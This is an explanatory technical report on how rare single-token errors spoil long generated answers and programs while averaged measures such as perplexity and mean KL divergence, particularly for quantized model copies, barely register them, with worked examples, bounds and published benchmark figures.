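# Rare single-token failures in long generated texts and why averaged metrics miss them

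## How models write token by token and how two models are compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A long answer or computer program takes thousands of these choices, and a single bad one can spoil it. But the usual measures of how well a model predicts text, or how closely a modified copy matches the original model, average over tokens, so one bad token in thousands barely changes them.

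In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded the small open model Llama-3.1-8B as it worked on a competition-style problem. The problem asks for the sum of the positive divisors of 500, then for the sum of the distinct primes that divide that result. The divisors sum to 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, so the answer is 2 + 3 + 7 + 13 = 25. The model reached 1,092 correctly, but when it wrote out the factors it put a 7 where the 3 belonged, and it answered 22, the sum of 2, 7 and 13. To find where the solution went wrong, Ko and colleagues had the model finish it 64 times from each position. The share of these continuations, called rollouts, that end correctly is the success probability at that position, and it collapsed at the 7.

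Programs break in the same way. If several hundred lines of code save their output to "results.csv" and a later line opens "result.csv", the program stops there, even if the rest of the code is correct.

### Choosing the next token

Most common English words are single tokens, while longer or rarer words split into several. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of the German word "Energieinhalt", which takes three. The book illustrates prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". A model might give a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. A real distribution covers the model's whole vocabulary, which can exceed 200,000 tokens, but four are enough to work through the arithmetic.

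The network produces the distribution, and a separate rule picks a token from it. Greedy choice, which engineers also call running the model at temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" comes up about 8 times in 100. Many systems sample but exclude the least probable tokens. Claude draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, typically 99 or 99.9 percent, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

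Suppose the rule picks "all". The model now takes "So long and thanks for all" as input and computes a new distribution, in which "the" has probability 0.77 and "your" 0.17. If the rule had picked "the" instead of "all", the model would have computed this distribution from a different text, and a second "the" would hardly be a sensible continuation. The network processes tokens that the user typed and tokens that the model produced in the same way. The model cannot go back and replace a token, so it can only correct itself in the text that follows.

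*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) treats a response as the product of a pipeline, in which a bad token can come from how the text is split into tokens, the network's computation, the rule that picks the token, or what the model has already written. The 7 in the factorisation could have been a less likely token sampled by chance or the token the model gave the highest probability, and we can't tell which from the finished text alone.

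### Loss, perplexity, KL divergence and total variation

The textbook distribution in the table serves as the reference model, the original that changed copies are compared against. The two copies in the table are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Reference | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

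Loss compares a model with a text. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 for the reference, 1.08 for Copy A and 0.36 for Copy B. Copy B has the lowest loss on this token only because it gave "all" the highest probability. If the text had continued with "the", Copy B's loss would have been 1.90 and the reference's 1.11.

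Cross-entropy is the average loss to expect when tokens arrive with probabilities p and the model predicts q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

If tokens occur with the reference's probabilities, the reference has a cross-entropy of 1.214 nats, Copy A 1.240 and Copy B 1.368. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, which gives 3.37, 3.45 and 3.93. A perplexity of 3.37 means that the next token is about as hard to predict as one drawn from 3.37 equally likely tokens.

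Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because the next token is uncertain. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) removes that part:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p, p)

For Copy A it is 0.026 nats and for Copy B 0.154. The same subtraction explains what perplexity measures on ordinary text. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) splits the cross-entropy into the entropy of the text, which is the same for every model under test, and the KL divergence between the text's true distribution and the model's. On a shared set of texts, a lower perplexity therefore means the model is closer to the process that produced the texts, but it doesn't show how close the model is to another model. A copy can give the actual token a lower probability than the original does at one position and a higher one at another, and still have the same perplexity.

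KL divergence is zero only when the distributions match. It depends on direction, so swapping the reference and Copy B in the formula changes the result from 0.154 to 0.143. It also has no upper limit. Suppose a copy moves nearly all of the 0.08 probability on "that" to "all", leaving "that" with one chance in a million. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.83 nats, over five times Copy B's, although only 0.08 of the probability has moved.

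Total variation measures how much probability has moved, and it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. It is 0.10 for Copy A, 0.26 for Copy B and 0.08 for the copy that gives "that" almost no probability. The probability of any event at that position differs between the two models by at most the total variation. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, prefer to report the overlap, which is one minus the total variation. The overlap is the highest rate at which the two models can pick the same token when their random draws are coordinated, and it is 90 percent for Copy A and 74 percent for Copy B. They call its average over positions the expected acceptance rate, and their usual threshold for a practically indistinguishable copy is 0.99.

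### Why copies differ from their originals

The most common reason to make these comparisons is quantization. A model has billions of numbers called weights, usually stored with 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to a coarser grid of values that takes fewer bits to store. With 4 bits the grid has 16 points, so if the weights in a block range from −0.8 to 1.2, neighbouring points are 0.13 apart and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.07. These small shifts carry through the model's layers and slightly change the next-token probabilities. Quantization also makes the model smaller and faster. One of Helcig and colleagues' quantized copies of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, at about 5 bits per weight, ran on one graphics processor instead of the two the original needed, and produced nearly three times as many tokens per second per processor.

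Anyone can make such a copy. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) notes that volunteers and companies have published hundreds for the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone. Running a full set of benchmarks on every copy costs too much, so people choosing one rely instead on KL divergence or perplexity, measured against the 16-bit original.

### Scoring on fixed text and free generation

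Nearly all of these measurements use existing text. The tester feeds the same passage to both models and compares their distributions at every position. This is called scoring on fixed text, or teacher forcing. When a model predicts position 51, the token it sees at position 50 is the passage's own, even if the model gave a different token a higher probability. In free generation, which is how people use a model, it continues from the tokens it has already generated.

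Helcig and colleagues compare the models on fixed text because two freely running models continue from different texts once they pick different tokens. Nobody can then say how much of a later difference comes from quantization and how much from the changed text. The researchers had the original Qwen3-8B answer 15 varied prompts with greedy decoding, then fed those answers to a copy quantized to 5.7 bits per weight. The copy's top choice differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 tokens, or 1.9 percent. They describe all 124 differences as stylistic, such as synonyms and punctuation.

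They also found the differences spread about evenly along the answers, and concluded that quantization errors do not compound over longer sequences. The test's design does not support that conclusion. The copy never had to continue from a token of its own, so no difference could cause another. The even spread does show that the copy was no worse at predicting late positions than early ones when the preceding text was the original's. The test did not follow any of the 124 alternatives to see what text they would have led to.

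In free generation, very small numerical differences can lead to different texts. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy choice and 1,000 tokens per answer. The weights stayed the same, but a server handles requests in batches of varying size. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which changes the results very slightly. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". By the end there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. When the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

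*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, in models that reason at length before answering, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change benchmark accuracy.

Perplexity also means something different when the text comes from the model under test. A low score then shows that the text is predictable, which can be true even of gibberish. Franca and Tong wrote a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus, beginning with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to". They scored its output with a fixed language model, a common way of grading text generators. The output had a perplexity of 19.6, better than the 20.7 of a trained generator with 1.3 billion parameters and not far from the 17.1 of real web pages.

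### Divergence, error and failure

In this report, a divergence is a difference between two next-token distributions. An error is a token that a careful reader would mark as a mistake. A failure is a spoiled output, such as a wrong final answer or a program that does not run. A divergence is not a reliable sign of an error, nor is an error a reliable sign of a failure, though people often treat them that way.

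Copy B in the table has about six times the KL divergence of Copy A, yet under greedy choice it writes "all", as the reference does, while Copy A writes "the". Copy A's choice is not an error, since "So long and thanks for the memories" is good English, just as it is correct to say that Feynman was born in Queens or in New York City. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found a similar pattern on mathematics problems. Given identical preceding text, a 3-bit copy and its original differed most at words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". None of these words is a mistake, but each can change the direction of the reasoning.

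Errors also occur with no divergence, because a perfect copy has a KL divergence of zero from its original and repeats every mistake the original makes. Ko and colleagues looked at tokens where the success probability dropped sharply in seven models. Depending on the model, between 38 and 82 percent of these were the model's most probable token. For Qwen3-8B, nearly half were tokens to which the model gave a probability close to 1. A copy that differs from its original at such a point may do better, and Nikolić and colleagues count prompts that a quantized copy gets right and the original gets wrong.

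An error does not always lead to failure either. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, the model Qwen3-4B miscalculated a value as 443 while solving a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It later wrote "But wait", redid the arithmetic and reached the right answer. Along the way, the probability of success fell to 0.16 and then rose back to 0.80. The two tokens where it fell most sharply were not the miscalculation, so a token can lower the probability of success without being wrong itself. Of the 358 solutions with at least one sharp drop, 32.4 percent still ended correctly.

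Faults are hard to notice when a model recovers from them this way. In late August 2025, a configuration mistake on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. Some users who had asked a question in English found Thai characters in the middle of the reply, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality that users were reporting. The company attributes this partly to noisy tests and partly to Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes.

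How easily a model can recover from a wrong token depends on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers two ways of judging an output. If the output must match a target token for token, the model cannot recover from any mismatch. If only the meaning counts, the output fails once the model can no longer reach the right meaning from what it has written. A file name in a program is close to the first case, and an essay is far from it. The 7 in the factorisation of 1,092 was somewhere in between. The model could still have multiplied its factors, got 2,548 and noticed the mistake, but most continuations from that point ended in a wrong answer.

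## What an average over tokens can and cannot guarantee

People who choose a quantized copy by its KL divergence usually look at the mean over all the tokens in a test. Two more invented copies, C and D, both have a mean of 0.001 nats on a test text of 10,000 tokens. Copy C diverges from the reference by 0.001 nats at every token. Copy D diverges by 0.0004 nats at 9,999 tokens and by 6 nats at the remaining one, for a total of 9,999 × 0.0004 + 6, or almost exactly 10 nats.

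If the reference gave one token a probability of 1 at that position, perhaps for a digit in a number it was repeating, the KL divergence there is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the same token. A divergence of 6 nats therefore means a probability of e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 percent. Copy D writes the right digit about once in 400 attempts, while Copy C would write it 99.9 percent of the time. Perplexity also barely changes. The bad token adds 6 nats to the total loss over 10,000 tokens, which raises perplexity from 3.370 to 3.372.

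Jumps of this size can happen. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones the model uses for a token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which such a switch lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, so the KL divergence at that token is at least 5.9 nats.

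The damage depends on whether the reference was certain of its token. If the reference had split its probability evenly between two good tokens and the copy had nearly eliminated one of them, the divergence could also reach 6 nats, but the copy would just write the other good token every time. Copy C may not be safe either, because its 0.001 nats could come from giving bad tokens slightly more probability at every step.

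The mean limits how many tokens can have a high divergence. The share of tokens with a divergence of at least d cannot exceed the mean divided by d. For example, if the divergences in a text add up to 10 nats, at most ten tokens can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, and at most one can have a divergence above 5 nats. But a single token's divergence can be as large as the mean times the number of tokens, so for a given mean, this maximum grows with the length of the text.

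### From single tokens to whole outputs

The probability of a whole output is the product of its next-token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for that output is therefore a sum with one term per token. Averaging this sum over the outputs that the reference writes gives the chain rule, which Li and colleagues prove as a lemma:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL(p(·|cₜ)‖q(·|cₜ)) ]

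P is the reference's distribution over whole outputs, Q is the copy's, cₜ is the prompt plus the text before token t, and E is the average over texts that the reference generates. So the divergence over whole outputs is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, without dividing by length.

Pinsker's inequality turns this sum into a limit on total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

The total divergence over a sequence therefore limits the gap between the two models' probabilities for any event that concerns a whole output, such as "the program crashes" or "the final answer is wrong". A total of 0.02 nats caps the gap at √(0.02/2) = 0.1, so if 3 percent of the reference's programs crash, at most 13 percent of the copy's do. The tester doesn't need a list of possible failures, because the cap covers all of them. The tester also doesn't need to generate text with the copy, because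 the divergences are measured on the reference's text and the cap still applies to what the copy writes on its own.

A small mean per token guarantees little about a long output because the total grows with length. A mean of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then caps the gap at 7.1. The gap can never exceed 1, so the inequality gives no information once the total reaches 2 nats. At Copy C's mean of 0.001 nats per token, it caps the gap at 0.1 for a 20-token output but gives no useful cap for a 2,000-token output. Capping the gap at 0.1 for a 10,000-token output would require a mean of two millionths of a nat per token. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, another standard result, always gives a cap below 1, but at a total of 10 nats that cap is 0.99998.

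Measuring total variation directly does not help much. The total variation between whole outputs is at most the sum of the expected token-level values. Helcig and colleagues set their threshold for a practically indistinguishable copy at an average overlap of 0.99. That is a mean total variation of 0.01 per token, so the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation, after 100 tokens.

The true gap may be far smaller than the cap, so a cap too high to rule anything out is not evidence of harm. Li and colleagues note that Pinsker's inequality is loose when the divergence comes from a few tokens in the vocabulary. In the "So long and thanks for" example, Copy B has a KL divergence of 0.154, for which the inequality caps total variation at 0.28, and the true value is 0.26. For the copy that nearly eliminated "that", the cap is 0.64, but the true value is only 0.08.

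A small mean divergence guarantees that short stretches from two models are hard to tell apart on average, however long the full text is. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers a test that reads k tokens to identify which of two models wrote them, when both continued from the same earlier text. Averaged over positions, the test's success rate on the two models can differ by at most √(k × m / 2), where m is the mean token-level divergence. With a mean of 0.001 and windows of 20 tokens, the limit is 0.1. Copy D is consistent with this bound because only about 20 of its nearly 10,000 windows contain the bad token. A reader who checks a random paragraph will probably find nothing wrong, but the guarantee is not enough for a program, which has to be right in every window.

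These guarantees have two conditions that published figures often fail to meet. The first is that the expectation in the chain rule must be taken over texts sampled from the reference model. A mean over encyclopedia articles covers different contexts, so multiplying it by the length of an answer does not give the sequence-level divergence for answers. Helcig and colleagues came closer by scoring their copy on the original model's own responses, but they used greedy decoding, which gave them a single response per prompt instead of a random sample.

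The guarantees also assume that both models sample from their full distributions. If they always pick the most likely token instead, even a small divergence can change which token is picked every time, as it did for Copy A.

### Rare contexts and the largest divergence

Li and colleagues prove that a small sequence-level divergence does not rule out a large divergence at a single token when all possible contexts are considered. In their proof, one context occurs in a fraction p of the reference model's outputs. The two models diverge by 1 nat in that context and agree exactly everywhere else. The maximum divergence is therefore 1 nat, while the sequence-level divergence is p nats by the chain rule. As p approaches zero, so does the sequence-level divergence, but the maximum stays at 1 nat. No function of the sequence-level divergence can therefore bound the maximum for every pair of models.

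The proof is sound, but the result is less alarming for someone using the copy than it looks. The models agree until they reach the bad context, so the copy reaches it exactly as often as the reference does. If p is one in a million, the copy's behaviour can differ in at most one output in a million. Copy D is more serious. If each of its long outputs contained a token like the bad digit, the sequence-level divergence would be about 10 nats, which is large but looks harmless when divided by 10,000.

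How much a rare context matters depends on who is using the model. The share p depends on the set of prompts, and a context that arises once in a million test prompts may come up daily for a programmer who works with one obscure library. An attacker can search for it. At the test rate, a service that produces a hundred million outputs will reach it about a hundred times.

Li and colleagues want the maximum for a narrower purpose. They study reinforcement learning in which one program generates a model's answers and another computes the updates, with slightly different arithmetic. Their bounds on the resulting error depend on the maximum divergence between the two programs, and they discard any answer on which the programs diverge too far. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, discarding answers whose maximum divergence exceeded 0.05 nats kept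 training stable, as did discarding answers whose mean divergence exceeded 0.001. When they doubled both thresholds, neither rule worked alone, but the two together did. In practice, the mean provided useful information that the maximum did not, even though the theory relies on the maximum.

### Perplexity when few tokens matter

Averages can also mislead when the important tokens are fairly common but still outnumbered. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang et al., 2024) examines why models with low perplexity on long documents often use them poorly. One of its tests, LongEval, fills the prompt with lines that each assign a five-digit number to a name such as "tender-clause", then asks for one of the numbers. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the model to find something far back in the text.

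Fang and colleagues computed perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the answer, at prompt lengths from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens:

| Model | Prompt length | Correct answers | Perplexity on the number | Perplexity on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B | 28,000 | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B | 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

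CLEX-7B lost most of its accuracy while its perplexity on the other tokens barely moved.

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find the tokens that depend on distant text. A strong model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only about the last 4,000 tokens. A key token must pass two tests. First, the full context must make it more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the short context does. Second, its probability with the full context must exceed e⁻², or 13.5 percent, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the preceding text. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens passed the first test. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

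Across nine models, LongPPL on these reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. The correlation should be negative, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores. Ordinary perplexity had a correlation between −0.1 and −0.2. On LongEval and a third benchmark, RULER, LongPPL reached −0.86 and −0.84, while ordinary perplexity correlated positively with scores. CLEX-7B had a better ordinary perplexity than Qwen2-7B (4.13 against 4.97) but a worse LongPPL (3.70 against 2.99).

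The result comes from only nine models and depends heavily on how one picks the tokens. Without the second test, the correlation with LongBench fell to −0.34 and those with the other benchmarks were close to zero. When each model picked its own key tokens, seven of the nine scored between 1.64 and 1.68, too close together for the measure to distinguish them. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that texts with fewer than ten key tokens gave unstable values with occasional extreme spikes, and excludes them.

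LongPPL also helps little where distant text doesn't matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures on short chains of reasoning using Gemma-3 4B. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with the outcome of interest, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) likewise reports that perplexity on short texts is a good guide to performance on short tasks, and that the link weakens only for long ones.

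LongPPL is still an average, but over fewer tokens. If 1,000 of Copy D's 10,000 tokens were key tokens and the bad digit was among them, its 6 nats would raise the average loss by 0.006 instead of 0.0006, which is ten times larger but still easy to miss. The correlations show that loss on key tokens indicates which models are generally good at using long documents, but not that LongPPL would catch a single failure by one of those models.

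### A wrong answer with almost perfect perplexity

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that such failures must exist for one simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones. The model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and it uses greedy choice. The proof builds on a 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues, which holds for most current ways of encoding word order. According to the theorem, a model's next-token distributions for two inputs are almost the same if the inputs have equal length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions.

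Suppose the model can copy every prefix of some infinite string, and at each step gives the correct bit a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. If one bit of a very long prefix is flipped, the fraction of changed positions is tiny, so the model's predictions hardly change and it still ranks the original bit highest at every step. It therefore outputs the original prefix and gets the flipped bit wrong.

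The loss on that bit may be large, but computer arithmetic keeps it finite, and the average divides it by the length of the string. If the model assigns the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8 nats. In a string of 10,000 bits that the model otherwise copies with certainty, the mean loss is 0.0014 and the perplexity is 1.0014. As the strings get longer, the perplexity of the failed copy approaches 1, the best possible value.

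Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, using strings of 0s and the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

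The theorem guarantees at least one failing string at each sufficiently large length, not that failures are common. It also assumes that the model reliably copies some infinite string. The task requires every symbol to match, so it resembles copying a long identifier or account number more than writing an essay. Checking whether the whole copy is correct would expose the failure.

The same paper also shows perplexity going wrong in the opposite direction, with too much weight on a few errors. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Its mean loss is

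−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

A model that is right 80 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a mean loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 90 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.999 has a mean loss of 0.69 nats, because each of its mistakes has a loss of 6.9 nats. Anyone choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. The more accurate model would also make fewer mistakes in a sampled output, so the large losses here are a poor guide to harm.

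Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect in a Transformer that they trained to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing a checkpoint by perplexity worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities.

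### Large divergences that leave good answers within reach

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic reading of the length problem in the chain rule. They argue that for many uses, what matters is whether the model gives good outputs enough probability that someone who draws several will find one, not the size of the sequence-level divergence. They agree that this divergence tends to grow with length, and prove that even for a very simple kind of model, with n training examples and outputs of H tokens, it can be at least H/(4n) however one fits the model.

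Their measure is the coverage profile. For a number N, it is the probability that an output y written by the reference satisfies

P(y) / Q(y) ≥ N

This measure is the share of the reference's outputs that the model makes at least N times less likely, so lower is better. The reference here is the process that produced the training data. N corresponds to a budget of attempts. If a model makes a good output 50 times less likely than the reference does, a user needs about 50 times as many attempts to get it, and some way to recognise it.

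KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y), and the coverage profile describes the upper tail of the same quantity. A small mean implies a small tail, because the coverage profile is at most KL(P‖Q) / (ln N − 1 + 1/N). But with a total KL divergence of 10 nats, this bound limits the uncovered share to one half only when N is above a billion.

The actual share can be far lower. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the reference answers "1" once in 1,000 times and "0" otherwise, and a model learns from 500 answers that happen to be all zeros. If the model matches the observed frequencies, it gives "1" a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, yet it leaves only one in 1,000 of the reference's answers uncovered.

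Chen and colleagues tested the idea on small Transformers that had to find a path through a layered network of numbered points, some of them dead ends. In one experiment each network had four valid paths, and the training data always used one particular path. A rule about odd and even numbers picked that path in 90 percent of the networks, and the opposite rule picked it in the other 10 percent. The two groups were too hard for the model to tell apart. As training went on, KL divergence kept falling, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, because the model was reducing its average loss by favouring the common rule at the expense of the rare one. For large N, the coverage profile predicted whether at least one of N attempts would be right better than KL divergence did. Choosing the version with the lowest KL divergence gave a worse model than choosing by an estimate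 of coverage.

Another experiment varied the path length, with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish. In 94 percent of the networks only one path was valid, and the model learned these quickly. Another 5 percent followed a rule that the model could not learn from the available data, with a choice to make in half the layers. A model that guesses evenly loses 0.69 nats at each choice, so its total loss on these networks grows with path length. KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile did not change, because the model was failing by a wider margin on the same small share of networks.

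Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to produce these effects, so the experiments show that KL divergence and coverage can fail to track each other, but they don't measure how often this happens in large language models. Coverage matters most to someone who can draw many outputs and check them. Copy D writes the right digit once in 400 attempts, so with a few thousand attempts and a reliable checker it would almost certainly succeed, but a user who takes the first answer will almost always get the wrong digit.

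The coverage profile would hardly separate Copy C from Copy D if it were computed on whole outputs. For a 10,000-token output, the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y) centres on about 10 nats for both, although those nats come from thousands of slightly altered word choices in Copy C and mostly from one digit in Copy D. Chen and colleagues suggest a variant for reasoning tasks that compares only the probabilities of the final answers. If the answer depends on the bad digit, the ratio for Copy D is about 400. The ratio for Copy C could be close to 1 if its many small differences affect only the wording.

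## Percentiles, tail averages and maxima

Copies C and D have the same mean divergence, but other summaries of the same 10,000 values make them easy to tell apart. The median is the middle value when the tokens are sorted by divergence, and the 99.9th percentile is the value that only one token in 1,000 exceeds. The tail average is the mean divergence of the tokens above such a cut-off, and the maximum is the largest divergence of any token.

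| Statistic (nats) | Copy C | Copy D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Median | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Maximum | 0.001 | 6 |

Copy D is better by the median and the 99.9th percentile, because its ordinary tokens are closer to the reference and neither statistic depends on its one bad token.

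### What each statistic leaves out

The median doesn't depend on how large the values in the worse half of the list are, even though they can account for most of the damage. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) compared a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B with the original at 768 positions. The two models had different top choices at 17 percent of the positions, and these positions accounted for 81 percent of the total divergence at the recommended sampling temperature. The median could miss all of that divergence, but it makes up most of the mean, so the mean does reflect bad tokens when they are common.

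A high percentile doesn't show how bad the tokens beyond it are. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* uses about 250,000 tokens. In a test of that size, the 99.9th percentile marks where the worst 250 tokens begin. If it is 0.4 nats, those 250 tokens could all be at 0.41 or all at 15.

The tail average includes them. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, give the standard definition, which comes from finance, where the percentile goes by the name of value at risk and the tail average by conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a score S at each token and a percentile level α,

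CVaR = min over τ of { τ + E[max(0, S − τ)] / (1 − α) }

The minimum occurs when τ is the percentile. The second term is then the average amount by which tokens exceed the percentile, divided by the share of tokens in the tail. For Copy D and α = 0.999, τ is 0.0004 and the average excess across all tokens is 6/10,000 = 0.0006, so the result is 0.0004 + 0.0006/0.001, or about 0.60. Bal and colleagues apply the formula to loss rather than divergence, but the arithmetic is the same. They use it to train small models on only the hardest tokens in each batch.

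A tail average still dilutes a single token. If the worst 250 tokens in a large test average 1 nat and one of them rises from 1 nat to 6, the tail average rises only from 1.00 to 1.02. Averaging over fewer tokens dilutes it less, and averaging over only the worst token gives the maximum. But the maximum depends on that token alone, so a copy whose largest divergence is 6 nats has the same maximum whether it has one such divergence or 500.

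### How the statistics depend on the size of the test

The estimate of a percentile becomes more stable as a test grows. In 10,000 independent tokens, about 10 lie above the true 99.9th percentile, give or take 3. In 250,000, about 250 do, give or take 16, so the estimate is fairly stable. One difficult passage can produce a run of large divergences, so real tokens are not independent and the true uncertainty is greater.

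The maximum keeps growing as more text is tested. If the amount of similar text doubles, there is an even chance that the new half contains a larger value than any in the old half. How fast the maximum grows depends on the shape of the tail. If the number of tokens above a divergence threshold falls tenfold each time the threshold rises by 2 nats, ten times as much text adds about 2 nats to the maximum. If the number only halves each time the threshold doubles, ten times as much text makes the maximum about ten times as large.

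The maximum also depends on luck. Suppose one token in 100,000 has a divergence of 6 nats and the rest are tiny. A 10,000-token test has a 10 percent chance of including such a token, and a 250,000-token test has a 92 percent chance. Two testers with different texts can therefore report maxima of 6 and 0.01 for the same copy. Maxima are only comparable between copies tested on the same text, and even then each maximum depends on a single position.

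Unlike the maximum, the tail average does not grow steadily as the test text gets longer, but one extreme token can still dominate it. Copy D's average over the worst 0.1 percent of tokens is 0.60 if the test text includes the bad digit and 0.0004 if it doesn't.

### What llama.cpp reports

Many of the published figures for quantized models come from the perplexity tool in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. According to its source file, *perplexity.cpp*, the tool prints the mean, median, minimum and maximum KL divergence, along with the 99.9th, 99th, 95th, 90th, 10th, 5th, 1st and 0.1th percentiles. It also prints perplexity, how often the two models have the same top choice, and a similar set of percentiles for the change in the probability of the token that actually came next, but it does not print a tail average.

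The tool cuts the test text into windows, 512 tokens long by default, and scores only the second half of each, so every scored token has a reasonable amount of text before it. At the default length, no token has more than 511 tokens before it, so the test cannot reveal a failure that occurs only in long contexts. The tool pools the scored tokens from all windows into one list and sorts it.

Only the mean comes with a margin of error, which, according to llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation, assumes that divergence per token follows a Gaussian distribution. The actual distribution is far from Gaussian, and the margin can mislead when the tail is long. For Copy D, the tool's formula gives 0.0010 ± 0.0006 if the test includes the bad digit. If it doesn't, the formula gives 0.0004 with a margin of zero, which makes the estimate look certain.

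The probability of the actual next token can rise or fall, and KL divergence does not show which. A rise is an improvement, because the copy predicted that token better than the original did. The largest rise was 44 percentage points for an 8-bit copy of Llama 2 7B and 24 for a 6-bit copy, although the 8-bit copy is much closer to the original on average, with a mean divergence of 0.0004 nats against 0.0021.

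### Unsloth's figures for one model

The company Unsloth publishes quantized models and tests them with these statistics. One table in its *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) gives the mean and 99.9th percentile for 29 copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and a second gives the maxima for four copies before and after an update on 5 March 2026. The pre-update file sizes match across the two tables, so the tables can be combined. All four copies are Unsloth's own products. The digit in each copy's name is roughly the number of bits per weight.

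| Copy | Old size (GB) | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Old maximum | New size (GB) | New maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K_XL | 12.0 | 0.0970 | 2.91 | 8.24 | 11.3 | 8.16 |
| Q3_K_XL | 16.1 | 0.0308 | 0.95 | 5.51 | 15.5 | 5.15 |
| Q4_K_XL | 19.2 | 0.0137 | 0.41 | 5.89 | 20.7 | 2.88 |
| Q5_K_XL | 23.2 | 0.0069 | 0.24 | 5.54 | 24.6 | 3.21 |

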